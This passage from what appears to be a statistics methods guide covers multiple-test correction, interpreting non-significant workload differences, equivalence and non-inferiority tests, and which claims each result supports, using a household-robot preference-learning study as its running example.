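With s = 0.8 and e = 1.2, 36 people and ten kitchens give a standard error of 0.16. Quadrupling the number of kitchens would reduce it only to 0.14, while doubling the number of people would reduce it to 0.11. Extra kitchens reduce the noise in each person's average but give no information about other people's preferences.

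#### Several outcomes

Schrum and colleagues illustrate the danger of multiple tests with a study that compared people's star signs with more than 200 diagnoses. It found that Leos were significantly more likely to go to hospital with gastrointestinal bleeding, and Sagittarians with a broken upper arm. About 11% of the robotics papers did not correct for testing several items related to one hypothesis. When Schrum and colleagues applied a strict correction to the p-values in these papers, on average 40% of the results were no longer significant.

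The household robot's team may need to correct for running two tests, depending on what it wants to claim. If it will call the focused method better only when both regret and workload improve, it can test each at 5%, because a false claim about either measure requires a false positive in that measure's test. If it will claim success when either one improves, it has two chances of a false positive and should test each at 2.5%.

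A correction also makes real differences easier to miss. In the 2025 TAC study, participants took about twice as long with the reward functions alone as with the TAC added. The p-value was 0.04, which was not significant after correction, but the TAC may still have saved time.

### When the difference in workload is not significant

Suppose a study with 12 people finds that workload is 3 points higher with the focused method, and the standard deviation of the differences is 10. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.32), but the 95% confidence interval runs from −3.4 to 9.4, so workload could be slightly lower with the focused method or much higher. This result is too imprecise to show that focused questions take no extra effort. A study of this size would miss a real difference of 5 points about two times in three.

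El Alaoui and colleagues, who also had 12 participants, say that their non-significant results do not establish equal mental workload. Researchers can more easily overlook this limitation when they check whether two groups were similar. In the 2026 TAC study, participants with the TAC rated their experience of designing rewards at 5.83 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.0 for those without it. The researchers report that the difference was not significant (p = 0.79) and conclude that experience is unlikely to explain their results. However, that p-value comes from a one-sided test of whether the TAC group had less experience, and a two-sided test gives about 0.42. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from −1.6 to 3.3 points, so the TAC group may have been considerably more experienced.

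Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains how to show that a difference is too small to matter, since no statistical test can show that it is exactly zero. Researchers first choose the smallest difference they would care about, here 5 points of workload. Then they run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference of −5 or lower and the other to rule out 5 or higher. If both are significant at the 5% level, the methods are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5.

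| People | Average difference | p-value, ordinary test | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 0.32 | −2.2 to 8.2 | Unclear |
| 12 | 0 | 1 | −5.2 to 5.2 | Unclear |
| 36 | 1 | 0.55 | −1.8 to 3.8 | Equivalent |
| 36 | 4 | 0.02 | 1.2 to 6.8 | Higher workload, perhaps by enough to matter |

With this much variation, a study with 12 people can't show equivalence even if the average difference is exactly zero. A study with 36 people has about an 80% chance of showing it if there is truly no difference.

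A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 200 people and an average difference of 2 points, the 95% interval would run from 0.6 to 3.4. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a study of whether repeating an opinion makes it seem truer, allowed for this by testing its paired ratings both for a difference and for whether any difference was too small to matter.

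The team has to justify the limit of 5 points and set it before seeing the data. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from research on back pain, where patients mark their pain on a line 100 millimetres long. Researchers use 9 millimetres as the smallest important difference because that is when patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". The team could set its limit the same way, by asking people in a pilot whether one session was more tiring than another and checking how many points of workload that difference corresponds to.

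If the team only wants to show that the focused method is not worse, it can drop the test for the lower limit, because nobody would object to a large fall in workload. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, which reanalyzed a failed attempt to replicate a brain-stimulation result, also used a one-sided test because only effects in one direction were of interest.

### Four possible results

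Stage two measured recovery and stage three measured effort, each with different people, so a claim that combines the results assumes that the two groups are alike. The held-out questions provide a partial check. If the focused method recovers assigned rewards better but doesn't predict people's own answers better, it may help people follow an instruction without helping them express what they want.

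| | Workload significantly lower | Workload not significantly lower |
|---|---|---|
| **Regret significantly lower** | "The focused method learns more accurately and takes less effort." | "The focused method learns more accurately." The team can add "without meaningful extra effort" only if workload passes a test that it is not worse. |
| **Regret not significantly lower** | "The focused method takes less effort." The team can add "without a meaningful loss of accuracy" only if regret passes a test that it is not worse. | No claim that the focused method is better. If both outcomes pass equivalence tests, the team can say that the choice makes no practical difference. |

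Each claim applies only to 15 questions, this robot, these five features and people like the participants. "Takes less effort" refers only to teaching the robot. A claim that people are happier with the trained robot has to be based on their ratings and choices in the ten kitchens, and a claim about reuse has to be based on the follow-up.

"Not significantly lower" can also mean clearly higher. If the focused method halves regret but adds 10 points of workload, you can't tell from either number whether the lower regret is worth the extra work. The follow-up is more useful for this, because by then participants have answered both systems' questions and seen both results. If most of them choose the focused system for the laundry, they probably consider the extra effort worth it.
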